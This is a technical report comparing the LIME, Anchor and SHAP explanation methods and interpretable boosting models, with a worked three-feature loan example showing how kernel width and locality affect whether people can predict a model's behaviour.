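# Local and Global Explanations of Machine-Learning Models: LIME, Anchor, SHAP and Interpretable Models, and How Well People Can Predict a Model from Them

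## Explanations, simulatability and what "local" means

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score or a decision. The individual entries in the input, such as income, debt and credit history, are its features. Many accurate models combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, so a person cannot follow the computation directly. Researchers call these black-box models. Accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to rely on such a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and validation data. A model could use the ID number and still score well on the validation data, but a list of the features behind a few of its predictions would reveal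 the problem.

Some researchers leave the trained model alone and use a separate method to explain its behaviour, which is called post-hoc explanation. Others replace the black box with an inherently interpretable model, one whose computation a person can read, such as a short set of rules. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew a similar distinction between transparent models and post-hoc interpretations, but warned that the label "transparent" is not always reliable, because a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, summarise the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, which is that they only approximate the model's true computation and may therefore mislead.

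Three of the four methods compared here are post-hoc. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a small weighted sum to the black-box model's outputs on altered copies of one input. Anchor, from the same three researchers, searches for a short if-then rule under which the model's prediction almost never changes. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides one prediction among the features so that their shares add up to the gap between that prediction and an average one. The fourth method, the explainable boosting machine, is an inherently interpretable model. It adds up contributions that a person can look up in one curve or table per feature. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues published its first implementation in *InterpretML*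 (2019).

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) claimed that people predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs more accurately and with less effort from a short local rule than from a list of weights. Testing this claim requires a measure of how well a person understands a model and a definition of "local", whose meaning is less obvious than it sounds.

### Predicting a model as a test of understanding

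Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that most evaluations of explanations came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evidence. The most direct comes from experts using the explanation in a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The second, which includes simulation tests, comes from ordinary people doing a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The third is the easiest to gather because it involves no people. It scores a formal stand-in, such as a model's sparsity, and is only as good as the earlier human evidence that the stand-in tracks understanding.

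The word "simulatability" has two senses in the literature. In Lipton's sense, which concerns the model alone, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. He noted that this is ambiguous for a decision tree, because the whole tree may be enormous while the path that any one input takes through it is short. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's sense and limits the depth of its decision trees to satisfy it. Hase and Bansal instead call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows their usage. In this behavioural sense, even a black-box model can be simulatable if it comes with a good enough explanation, and an experimenter can compare a rule, a set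 of weights and a readable model by how well each helps people predict a model's behaviour. This report uses the behavioural sense from here on.

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two simulation tests, one of which is forward simulation, where a person receives an explanation and an input and must state the model's output for that input. Taken literally, this test can be trivial. A LIME explanation, for example, comes with a predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of an input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explanation and for prediction. In their own stricter version, people study explanations of some inputs and then predict the model's outputs on others.

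Counterfactual simulation starts from an input that the person has already seen, together with the model's output for it and an explanation of that output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version the person must say what would have to change for the model to return some desired output instead. Hase and Bansal turned the task round. They edit the input themselves and ask the person for the model's output on the edited version, because collecting predictions is easier to scale than collecting creative edits. Their version has become the usual one, and it is the meaning of counterfactual simulation in what follows. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which applies it to question-answering models, writes the test compactly. Let x be the original input, y the model's output for it, e the explanation and x′ the edited input. A predictor P guesses the model's output on x′ twice:

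- without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation e has helped if people guess correctly more often with it than without it. The guesses without e are a necessary baseline because many edits don't change the output, and a person who always answers "same as before" could do well on those items. Hase and Bansal addressed this by choosing edits that left the output the same half the time.

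Forward simulation requires a person to apply something learned from one case to another, often from memory. But in the counterfactual test, the person can see the explanation and has to judge whether it still applies after the edit.

Neither test measures whether people like the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim kept preference as a separate experiment, in which people choose the better of two explanations, and there is evidence that the separation is needed. Hase and Bansal had people rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and compared the ratings with success at counterfactual simulation. On movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. That interval allows for a modest link, as they point out, but it does not support using satisfaction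 as a substitute for a prediction test.

Predicting the model also differs from predicting the truth, because the right answer in a simulation test is whatever the model outputs, including its mistakes. Hase and Bansal's model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right about 83% of the time. Someone who knew every person's real income but nothing about the model would therefore match its output on about 83% of ordinary cases. To remove this shortcut, Hase and Bansal chose test inputs on which the model was right half the time, so that someone who knew only the true answers would score 50%.

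The results of such experiments also depend on whether people may decline to answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, a short precursor of the Anchor paper, split a person's ability to predict a model into how often people think they can do it, how accurate they then are, and how much effort it takes. The Anchor paper calls the accuracy part human precision, which is the share of correct answers among the cases in which a person felt able to predict the model. This measure is appealing because a person who is confidently wrong has not understood the model. But a cautious person can reach a high human precision by answering only the easiest cases, so Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input.

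### What makes an explanation local

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, give a definition that is precise enough to work with. Let f be a model that sorts inputs into two classes. A local explanation of f at an input x is a pair (R, g). Here R is a region, a set of inputs that includes x, and g is a simple classifier that should give the same answers as f throughout R. Two quantities describe the pair, both with x′ drawn at random from the data:

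- local loss = the probability that g(x′) differs from f(x′), given that x′ lies in R
- local mass = the probability that x′ lies in R

One explanation of a spam filter might be "messages that contain the word *invoice* go to spam". The region is the set of messages with that word, and g is the constant answer "spam". If 4% of all messages contain the word and the filter sends 95% of those to spam, the local mass is 0.04 and the local loss is 0.05. In the Anchor paper's terms, the explanation has a coverage of 4% (the share of inputs to which it applies) and a precision of 95% (the share of covered inputs on which it gives the model's actual output).

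Neither the loss nor the local mass is enough on its own. If R contains only the input x, a constant g that repeats the model's answer has zero loss but adds nothing to the prediction. If R covers every possible input, g has to replace the model everywhere, and if a simple g could do that, nobody would need the complicated model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat local mass as a property to report and do not give an ideal value, though they prove that small regions make explanations hard for outsiders to check.

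Anchor fits the definition directly, since its region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule and g is a constant. LIME fits it more loosely, with g a linear function on an unstated region around x. SHAP does not fit it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say it is unclear which region a set of SHAP values would belong to, or what the local classifier would be.

In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) define an explanation on a region as a low-complexity model whose error there is close to the lowest achievable. The explanation is local if the region is a ball around one input x, and global if the region is the whole set of inputs relevant to the task. Under this definition, local and global explanations differ only in the size of the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's definition allows a broader range of regions than balls. For example,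 a rule that fixes two of twelve features covers inputs that may be very far from x in the other ten.

In everyday use, "local" runs together four questions about an explanation:

- Scope: does it concern one prediction or all of them?
- Reference distribution: which inputs did the method sample or compare with in order to compute it?
- Region of validity: on which inputs does it describe the model correctly?
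- Disclosure: can the reader tell which inputs those are?

Most writers use "local" to describe an explanation's scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast global interpretability, which is knowing what patterns are present in general, with knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a loan application was rejected. They suggest that looking for bias requires the general patterns, while justifying one decision requires the specific reasons. SHAP is local in this sense because it assigns each feature an importance "for a particular prediction", as Lundberg and Lee put it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies both SHAP and LIME as "local feature attribution". SHAP values can also be made global, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes how to average the values for single predictions over the data to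 measure a feature's overall importance. An explainable boosting machine has both scopes because the same additive parts give an overview of the whole model and an exact account of any single prediction, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out.

The reference distribution is a separate matter, and in the usual form of SHAP it is not local. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* that SHAP simulates the absence of a feature by drawing replacement values from the whole population, and that the version of LIME for tabular data also samples from a global distribution. They show the consequence with a function of two features whose output is 2x₂² when x₁ is above zero and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ held at 2, the output is 8 on one side of the boundary at x₁ = 0 and −4 on the other. SHAP and tabular LIME gave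 x₁ an importance of the same size however far the input lay from the boundary, although one might expect x₁ to matter most close to it, where a small change in x₁ flips the output.

That result is correct as a comparison with the population. About half the population lies on the other side, so an input deep inside the positive side does owe its higher output to x₁. But the result is misleading about the effect of small changes to the input. The choice of comparison group can even change the sign of an attribution for the same model and input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also describe an input at which the model's output is lower than at any nearby input but higher than the population average. Ordinary SHAP gives a positive attribution there, while their variant, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives a negative one because it puts more weight on reference points near the input.

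There is also no standard comparison group. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that common choices include an input of all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. Their taxonomy has separate entries for "Compared to what?" and "Which neighbourhood is local?", and they ask researchers to report the choices behind an attribution along with the attribution.

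The reference distribution does not determine the region of validity, so an explanation computed from nearby inputs may not hold nearby. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fitted a straight-line approximation to their function close to the input. For inputs just below the boundary, with x₁ between −0.4 and 0, the line gave x₂ a clearly positive importance, although a larger x₂ (in absolute terms) lowers the output everywhere on that side. The neighbourhood probably reached across the boundary, so the line had to fit both sides.

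According to the Anchor paper, LIME and Anchor can draw altered inputs from the same distribution and still produce explanations that are valid over different regions. Anchor searches for conditions under which the prediction stays the same and stops when it finds them, so the size of its region depends on how the model behaves around x. LIME gives samples closer to x more weight and returns the coefficients that fit best, even if the fit is poor. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in the LIME paper that faithfulness near one input does not imply faithfulness elsewhere, and that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

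The Anchor paper emphasizes that a set of LIME weights does not indicate which inputs it applies to, whereas an anchor's conditions define the region it covers. Someone who reads "if the FICO score is at most 649, the model predicts a bad loan" (FICO is a common American credit score) knows that the rule does not cover an applicant with a score of 700. Ribeiro and colleagues had already proposed in 2016 to estimate how faithful a LIME explanation is on its own samples and to show users the estimate. This narrows the difference a little, since it would warn users about a poor fit, but they would still not know where a good fit ends. An explainable boosting machine avoids this problem because its curves are the model and hold for every input.

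### A small loan model

To compare the methods on numbers, it helps to have a model that they can all explain and that a reader can check by hand. The one used from here on decides loan applications from three yes/no features: whether the applicant's income is high, whether the applicant's debt is low, and whether the applicant's credit history is good. All eight combinations are equally likely. The model computes

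score = 0.1 + 0.3 (if credit history is good) + 0.5 (if income is high and debt is low)

and approves an application with a score of 0.5 or more.

| Income | Debt | Credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | good | 0.9 (applicant A) | approve |
| high | low | bad | 0.6 | approve |
| high | high | good | 0.4 | reject |
| high | high | bad | 0.1 | reject |
| low | low | good | 0.4 (applicant B) | reject |
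| low | low | bad | 0.1 | reject |
| low | high | good | 0.4 | reject |
| low | high | bad | 0.1 | reject |

Applicant A has a high income, low debt and a good history, and the model approves the loan with a score of 0.9. Applicant B differs from A only in having a low income, and the model rejects the loan with a score of 0.4.

This model is small enough to understand without an explanation method. LIME, Anchor and SHAP can still treat it as a black box, since they need only its outputs, and we can use the table to check whether their explanations are true of the model.

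The model contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A high income adds 0.5 to the score when debt is low but nothing when debt is high, so no single number can express the effect of income. A good credit history always adds 0.3 to the score but never changes the decision. It lifts rejected applicants only from 0.1 to 0.4, which is still below the threshold, and approved applicants are above the threshold without it. An explanation of the score and an explanation of the decision can therefore differ on credit history and both be correct.

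Treating the eight combinations as equally likely is a simplification. It makes the features independent, so swapping one applicant's income for another's never produces an unrealistic person, as it often would in real data. It also avoids a dispute over how SHAP should fill in an absent feature. The two main ways are to draw from the whole population or only from people who share the applicant's known features, and Sarpong and Commey note that these give the same result only when features are independent.

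In a forward simulation test, a participant who has studied the explanation of A's approval might have to predict the decision for a person with low income, high debt and a good history. The correct answer is "reject". In a counterfactual simulation test, the participant might see the same approval and explanation, then have to predict the decision if A's debt were raised. The score falls to 0.4, so the correct answer is again "reject". In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the counterfactual test, the participant would see B's rejection and have to say what must change for an approval. The only single change that works is a higher income. None of these answers depends on whether B would have repaid the loan.

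## How LIME fits weights around one input

To find the weights that make up its explanation of one input, such as applicant A, LIME goes through five steps, which Ribeiro and colleagues set out in their 2016 paper:

1. Describe the input by yes/no features that a person can read. In a text, each feature records whether a particular word is present. In an image, it records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. These need not be the features that the model itself uses.
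2. Create altered copies of the input by switching some of these features off at random.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, so that errors on close copies count more than errors on distant ones.

In symbols, let f be the model, x the input, z an altered copy and z′ the list of zeros and ones that describes the copy. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

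L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For a weighted sum it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which amounts to a hard limit on the length of the explanation. L adds up the squared errors of g, each multiplied by the closeness of the copy:

L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, such as cosine distance for text, and σ is the width of the kernel π_x. An unaltered copy has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses K features with the lasso, a regression method that drops weak features, and then computes their weights by least squares.

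In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right about 94% of the test posts. But LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

The choice of readable features also limits what LIME can express. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels photographs as retro because they are sepia-toned, and a list of visible and hidden patches cannot convey that reason.

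### LIME on the loan model

For tabular data, the LIME library's documentation describes a slightly different way of making copies. LIME redraws each categorical feature from the training data and records a 1 if the new value matches the original. In the loan model, the copies of A therefore spread evenly over all eight combinations, and only the kernel makes the fit local.

Suppose that each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by r, a number between 0 and 1. A copy with two changes then has weight r². Since a feature counts 1 when unchanged and r when changed, the weighted chance that it is unchanged is

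p = 1/(1 + r)

When p is close to 1, copies that resemble the applicant dominate the fit. When p is 0.5, all copies count equally. To keep the arithmetic exact, assume that LIME uses all three features, draws a very large number of copies and fits the sum by ordinary least squares. Its explanation of A's score is then

score ≈ (0.1 − 0.5p²) + 0.5p (if income is high) + 0.5p (if debt is low) + 0.3 (if credit history is good)

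A high income adds 0.5 only when debt is low. Debt stays low in a share p of the weighted copies, so a high income adds 0.5p on average. The same reasoning gives 0.5p for low debt. Credit history is not part of the interaction, so LIME recovers its 0.3 exactly. In this setting, a LIME weight is the average difference in the model's output between copies that keep the feature and copies that change it, and the kernel determines how much each copy counts.

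At p = 0.9, the weights in A's explanation are 0.45 for high income, 0.45 for low debt and 0.3 for good history. For applicant B, who has a low income, the weight of low debt falls to 0.05, because only 10% of B's weighted copies have a high income and low debt adds nothing to the score without a high income. Each explanation fits well near its own applicant. A rise in A's debt would lower the score by 0.5, while a rise in B's debt would not change it.

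The trouble starts when someone carries the weights to another applicant. B's explanation at p = 0.9 is

score ≈ 0.055 + 0.45 (if income is high) + 0.05 (if debt is low) + 0.3 (if credit history is good)

(LIME would list B's own value, "income is low", with a weight of −0.45, which is equivalent.) For an applicant with a high income, high debt and a good history, the sum is 0.055 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.805, so a reader would expect approval. The model gives 0.4 and rejects the application. The reader would make the same mistake if the history were bad, because the explanation gives 0.505 and the model gives 0.1. B's explanation leads to the right decision on the other six combinations, and A's happens to do so on all eight, although some of A's scores are far off.

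The library also returns a measure of fit, R², which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the weighted sum accounts for. For B it would be 0.93, a high value, even though the explanation fails on two combinations. Both of these have high income and high debt, while B has low income and low debt, so together they carry only 1% of the total weight and barely affect either the fit or R².

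To explain the decision, a user can give LIME a 1 for approval and a 0 for rejection instead of the score. A's weights at p = 0.9 then become 0.9 for income, 0.9 for debt and 0 for credit history, which never changes the decision.

### How local the default setting is

The kernel width sets how large a region around the applicant LIME uses to fit the weights. Readers can't tell the width from the weights, which is why the Anchor paper criticizes LIME's coverage as unclear. Many users also never choose a width, because the library supplies a default.

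The library's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, according to a copy of its source code, Hugging Face's *lime tabular*. With three features, that is about 1.30. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a formula for the library's kernel that divides the squared distance by 2σ², instead of σ² as in the 2016 paper. The squared distance is the number of changed features, so r = exp(−1/(2 × 1.30²)), or about 0.74, and p is about 0.57. That is much closer to 0.5, the value for no locality, than to the 0.9 used above, which would need a width of about 0.48.

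| Applicant and setting | High income | Low debt | Good history | Constant | LIME's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, p = 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.300 | −0.305 | 0.895 | 0.9 |
| B, p = 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.405 | 0.4 |
| A, default (p ≈ 0.57) | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.300 | −0.064 | 0.809 | 0.9 |
| B, default (p ≈ 0.57) | 0.287 | 0.213 | 0.300 | −0.022 | 0.491 | 0.4 |
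| A, p = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.300 | −0.025 | 0.775 | 0.9 |
| B, p = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.300 | −0.025 | 0.525 | 0.4 |

At p = 0.5, every applicant gets the same weighted sum, which wrongly predicts approval for B. At the default width, the explanations for A and B differ only slightly. Low debt has a weight of 0.287 near A and 0.213 near B, although its actual effect is 0.5 for A and zero for B. A good credit history also gets the largest weight in A's explanation, ahead of the two features that decide whether A gets the loan.

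Sources disagree about the default width. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75 × the number of features), which is 1.5 here and gives a p of about 0.56. The conclusion is the same with either width, and it isn't limited to models with three features. In the library's formula, the squared width is proportional to the number of features, so a copy in which every feature has changed always keeps about 41% of the weight of an unaltered one.

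By default, the library cuts each numerical feature into four ranges that hold equal shares of the training data, and the kernel counts only how many features fall outside the input's range. An income slightly above that range therefore counts as changed just as much as one ten times as high. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that a copy can lie very close to the input and still count as far away. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues similarly criticise LIME's weights for favouring copies with fewer altered features, which are not necessarily the closest to the input.

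### What happens when the width changes

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, tested how closely LIME follows a model near the input. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on points arranged in two interlocking crescents, then used LIME to explain predictions at three scattered points. The boundary between the two classes runs in a different direction near each point, but the three lines LIME fitted had similar slopes. They resembled a rough boundary for the whole data set because features that matter everywhere had hidden the ones that matter locally.

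They also measured how well LIME's weighted sum agreed with the model inside a small sphere around each input, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On a credit data set, the average was 0.67 with the default width and 0.70 with a narrower, tuned width. Their own method, which finds the nearest point where the model's decision flips and then samples around it, reached 0.85. On a tennis data set, the default width scored 0.85, the narrower width 0.83 and their method 0.98. Where the copies come from therefore seems to matter more than how LIME weights them. However, their method explains something somewhat different from LIME, because it describes the nearest boundary rather than the surroundings of the input.

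Making the kernel much narrower would work in the loan model, where the weights approach the exact effects of changing one feature at a time as p approaches 1. With a finite sample, it can fail badly. *s-LIME* (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data and found that at a width of 0.1 all of LIME's weights were zero. This is probably because the library uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. When almost no copy is close enough to count, the penalty outweighs the data.

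A feature's weight can also disappear at a less extreme width. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) tested a simplified version of tabular LIME on a known model, 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME correctly gave those eight features weights of about zero. But it gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, even though the two matter equally in the model. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ disappeared but that of x₁ did not. They concluded that readers should not rely much on the size of the weights, and they found no principled way to choose the width.

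Some of Garreau and von Luxburg's results favour LIME. They proved that for linear models, each weight is proportional to the feature's true effect, with a multiplier that depends on the width and on where the input lies in its range. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, their analysis of the library's default version, they proved that features the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that small changes to the model change the explanation only slightly. For models built from decision trees, however, they found artefacts that could mislead a reader.

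### Why two runs can disagree

LIME draws its copies at random, so running it twice on the same input gives slightly different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, and gave a formula for those values. When the kernel is very wide, the formula reduces to a comparison of averages. In the loan model, the average score is 0.375 overall and 0.5 among people with a high income, a difference of 0.125. For a feature with two values, the formula doubles this difference, which gives the 0.25 in the bottom rows of the table.

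The number of copies needed depends on the problem. The library's default is 5,000, which in the loan model would keep the run-to-run variation in the income weight to a few thousandths. The number required by Garreau and von Luxburg's proof rises steeply as the number of features grows or the kernel gets narrower. They say that for widths below 1, their result is hard to use in practice beyond about ten features. LIME may still be stable there, since the proof may require more copies than the method needs, but narrowing the kernel to make an explanation more local does make it less reliable. In their experiments, they usually ran LIME 100 times on each input and reported the spread, because the ranking of the features could change between runs. Later variants such as *GLIME* (2023) are designed to give more stable explanations.

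LIME's explanations can also be unstable between similar inputs, and using more copies does not fix this. The weights depend only on which range each numerical value falls into. Two applicants in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from noise, but if one earns slightly more and crosses a cut-off, that applicant's explanation can change completely.

### Stating where an explanation holds

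If no width is right for every input, one alternative is to report which inputs each explanation covers. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) rejects a single correct level of locality and proposes studying coverage alongside accuracy and complexity. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) go further and attach an explicit region to an explanation such as LIME's.

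Their region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They require the explanation to match the model to within a user-chosen tolerance ε on at least 99% of the box's volume, with at least 99% confidence. To test a candidate box, their algorithm draws random points inside it and accepts the box only if the explanation is within ε of the model at every point. A single test at those settings needs 459 points, and the algorithm makes each test stricter to allow for repeated attempts.

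In the loan model, with a tolerance of 0.1, B's explanation at p = 0.9 is accurate for everyone with a low income. It is equally accurate for everyone with low debt, so there are two largest boxes, each covering half the combinations. Printing either condition beside the weights would warn readers not to apply them to someone with a high income and high debt.

Finding the largest box gets much harder as the number of features grows. Havasi and colleagues proved that in the worst case the number of model evaluations grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm finds a large box, though not necessarily the largest. It finds limits for one feature at a time, then merges features in stages and tightens the limits. The guarantee applies to the volume of the box, so a box can meet it even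 if most real applicants fall into the 1% where the explanation fails.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) changed the weighted sum in what they call probabilistic linear explanations. The sum uses at most k features and must equal the model's output at the input being explained, a condition they call anchoring. LIME doesn't require this, which is why its sum for A is 0.809 at the default width when the model's score is 0.9. In one of their examples, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation assigns −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to exactly 8%.

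An explanation of this kind defines a region containing all inputs whose weighted sum equals that of x. The explanation's relevance error is the average squared difference between the model's outputs in that region and f(x), divided by four. Minimising this error directly is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead, which is the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output over all the sampled inputs, again divided by four. They proved that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. Each changed feature multiplies an input's probability by e^(−σ), so a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood, the opposite of LIME's width. Since e^(−σ) is the r of the loan example, the multiplier in the bound equals (1/p)^k. For three features, it is 1.37 at p = 0.9, about 5.3 at LIME's default and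 8 when there is no locality. The same fidelity error therefore puts a much lower limit on the relevance error when the neighbourhood is tight.

In their experiments they varied σ, which the user still has to choose, along with the number of features allowed and the number of samples. Both of their algorithms, one exact and one approximate, had a lower relevance error than LIME throughout, so the advantage did not depend on one favourable choice of locality. However, they designed the algorithms with this measure in mind, and LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, which they attribute to its not being anchored. The approximate algorithm needs more samples for tighter neighbourhoods, and the number required for its guarantee grows roughly as e^(2σ). The exact algorithm avoids this growth but could not certify the best answer on the largest data sets.

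When the weights cannot offset one another, the region is the same as that of an if-then rule. Suppose an explanation of applicant A gives positive weights to high income and low debt and no weight to credit history. Only applicants with a high income and low debt reach the same total as A, so those are the rule's two conditions. The model approves everyone in the region, although their scores vary between 0.6 and 0.9.

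## How Anchor finds a rule that holds around one input

Anchor searches directly for an if-then rule, whereas Koriche and colleagues' weighted sums amount to one only in special cases. Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor for an input x as a set of conditions A that x meets, such that the model f almost always gives the same output for inputs that meet A as it gives for x. Each condition concerns one readable feature, for example requiring a certain word to be present or a FICO score to fall in a certain range.

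Let D be the distribution from which the method draws altered copies z of the input, and let D(z|A) be the same distribution restricted to copies that meet the conditions. The precision and coverage of a rule are then:

- prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), with z drawn from D(z|A)
- cov(A) = the probability that z meets A, with z drawn from D

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Since the model is a black box, Anchor can only estimate the precision from samples, so it asks for a precision of at least τ with a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05. Many rules may pass this test. One that always does is the rule that lists every feature of x, which is useless because it covers almost nothing else. Anchor therefore looks for the rule with the largest coverage:

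maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives an example from restaurant reviews. A classifier labelled a review as positive, and the anchor was the set of words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The anchor's precision was 0.97, and its coverage across the whole collection of reviews was 0.12.

### The search

If an input has 30 features, and each can be in the rule or out of it, there are about a billion possible rules. Anchor doesn't try them all. It builds rules up one condition at a time:

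1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Form candidates by adding to it each condition that is true of x.
3. Estimate the candidates' precision by sampling and keep the most precise ones.
4. Check whether any of these reaches the required precision. If so, remember the one with the largest coverage.
5. Extend the kept rules by one more condition and repeat, until no remaining candidate covers more than the best anchor found so far.

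Step 3 takes most of the time, because every sample requires running the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. To play it, Anchor draws one altered copy of the input that meets the rule and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, chooses which rules to play so that few samples go to clearly bad ones. It keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision and compares the rule that looks best so far with the other rule whose interval reaches highest. It samples from both until the second rule could be better by at most a set tolerance, 0.1 by default.

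The best candidate rule may still have a precision below τ, so Anchor keeps sampling until it can establish with enough confidence whether the rule reaches τ. Even a perfect rule needs at least 59 samples to show with 95% confidence that its precision is above 0.95. If its true precision were 0.95, the chance of all 59 copies keeping the prediction would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Anchor needs more samples than this because it has to allow for the many candidates it tests.

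Anchor keeps ten candidate rules at each step of its search, a method known as beam search. If it kept only the best one, it could never undo a bad early choice, and it would return the first anchor it reached, whatever its coverage. Anchor can also drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor so far, since adding conditions never increases coverage. Lopardo and colleagues report that the default code for text instead returns the shortest rule it finds, because computing coverage takes a lot of computation and users often have no collection of documents to compute it on. Short rules usually cover more, but this is not guaranteed.

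Anchor's running time depends mostly on how slow the model is. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 0.18 seconds per anchor for boosted trees that predict income, and 513 seconds for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a sentiment task. Their version starts from general rules saved from similar inputs, which cut the 513 seconds to 59. Its rules were somewhat longer, with an average of 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3.

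### Anchors for the loan model

In the loan model, all eight combinations of features are equally likely, so we can work out the precision and coverage of every rule by counting rows.

| Applicant | Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (approved) | none | 1/4 | 1 |
| A | income high | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | debt low | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | history good | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A | income high and debt low | 1 | 1/4 |
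| A | all three conditions | 1 | 1/8 |
| B (rejected) | none | 3/4 | 1 |
| B | income low | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | debt low | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | history good | 3/4 | 1/2 |

For applicant A, no single condition has a precision above 1/2. Whether the search starts with income or debt, adding the other raises the precision to 1, so the anchor is "if income is high and debt is low, approve". Adding the credit history would halve the coverage without raising the precision.

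For applicant B, one condition is enough, and the anchor is "if income is low, reject". Adding a condition can make a rule worse. Under the empty rule, 3/4 of the copies are rejected like B, but only 1/2 of the copies with low debt are, because the model approves only applicants with low debt.

Anchor does not score the features. It only includes them in the rule or leaves them out, so A's anchor does not show whether income matters more than debt. Anchor also explains only the decision, not the model's score. An applicant with a high income, low debt and a bad history has a score of 0.6 instead of A's 0.9, but gets the same anchor.

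Ranking features with Anchor requires making up a score. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) uses one minus the share of the data that meets the condition on a feature. This measures how rare the condition is, which may have nothing to do with the model. For A, the scores look sensible, with 1/2 for income, 1/2 for debt and 0 for credit history. But if only 10% of applicants had a high income and 90% had low debt, income would score 0.9 and debt 0.1, although the model requires both for an approval.

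### Sufficient but not necessary

An anchor is a set of conditions sufficient to make the model's prediction almost certain. If any condition fails, the anchor gives no information about the prediction, because the model may still make the same prediction for other reasons.

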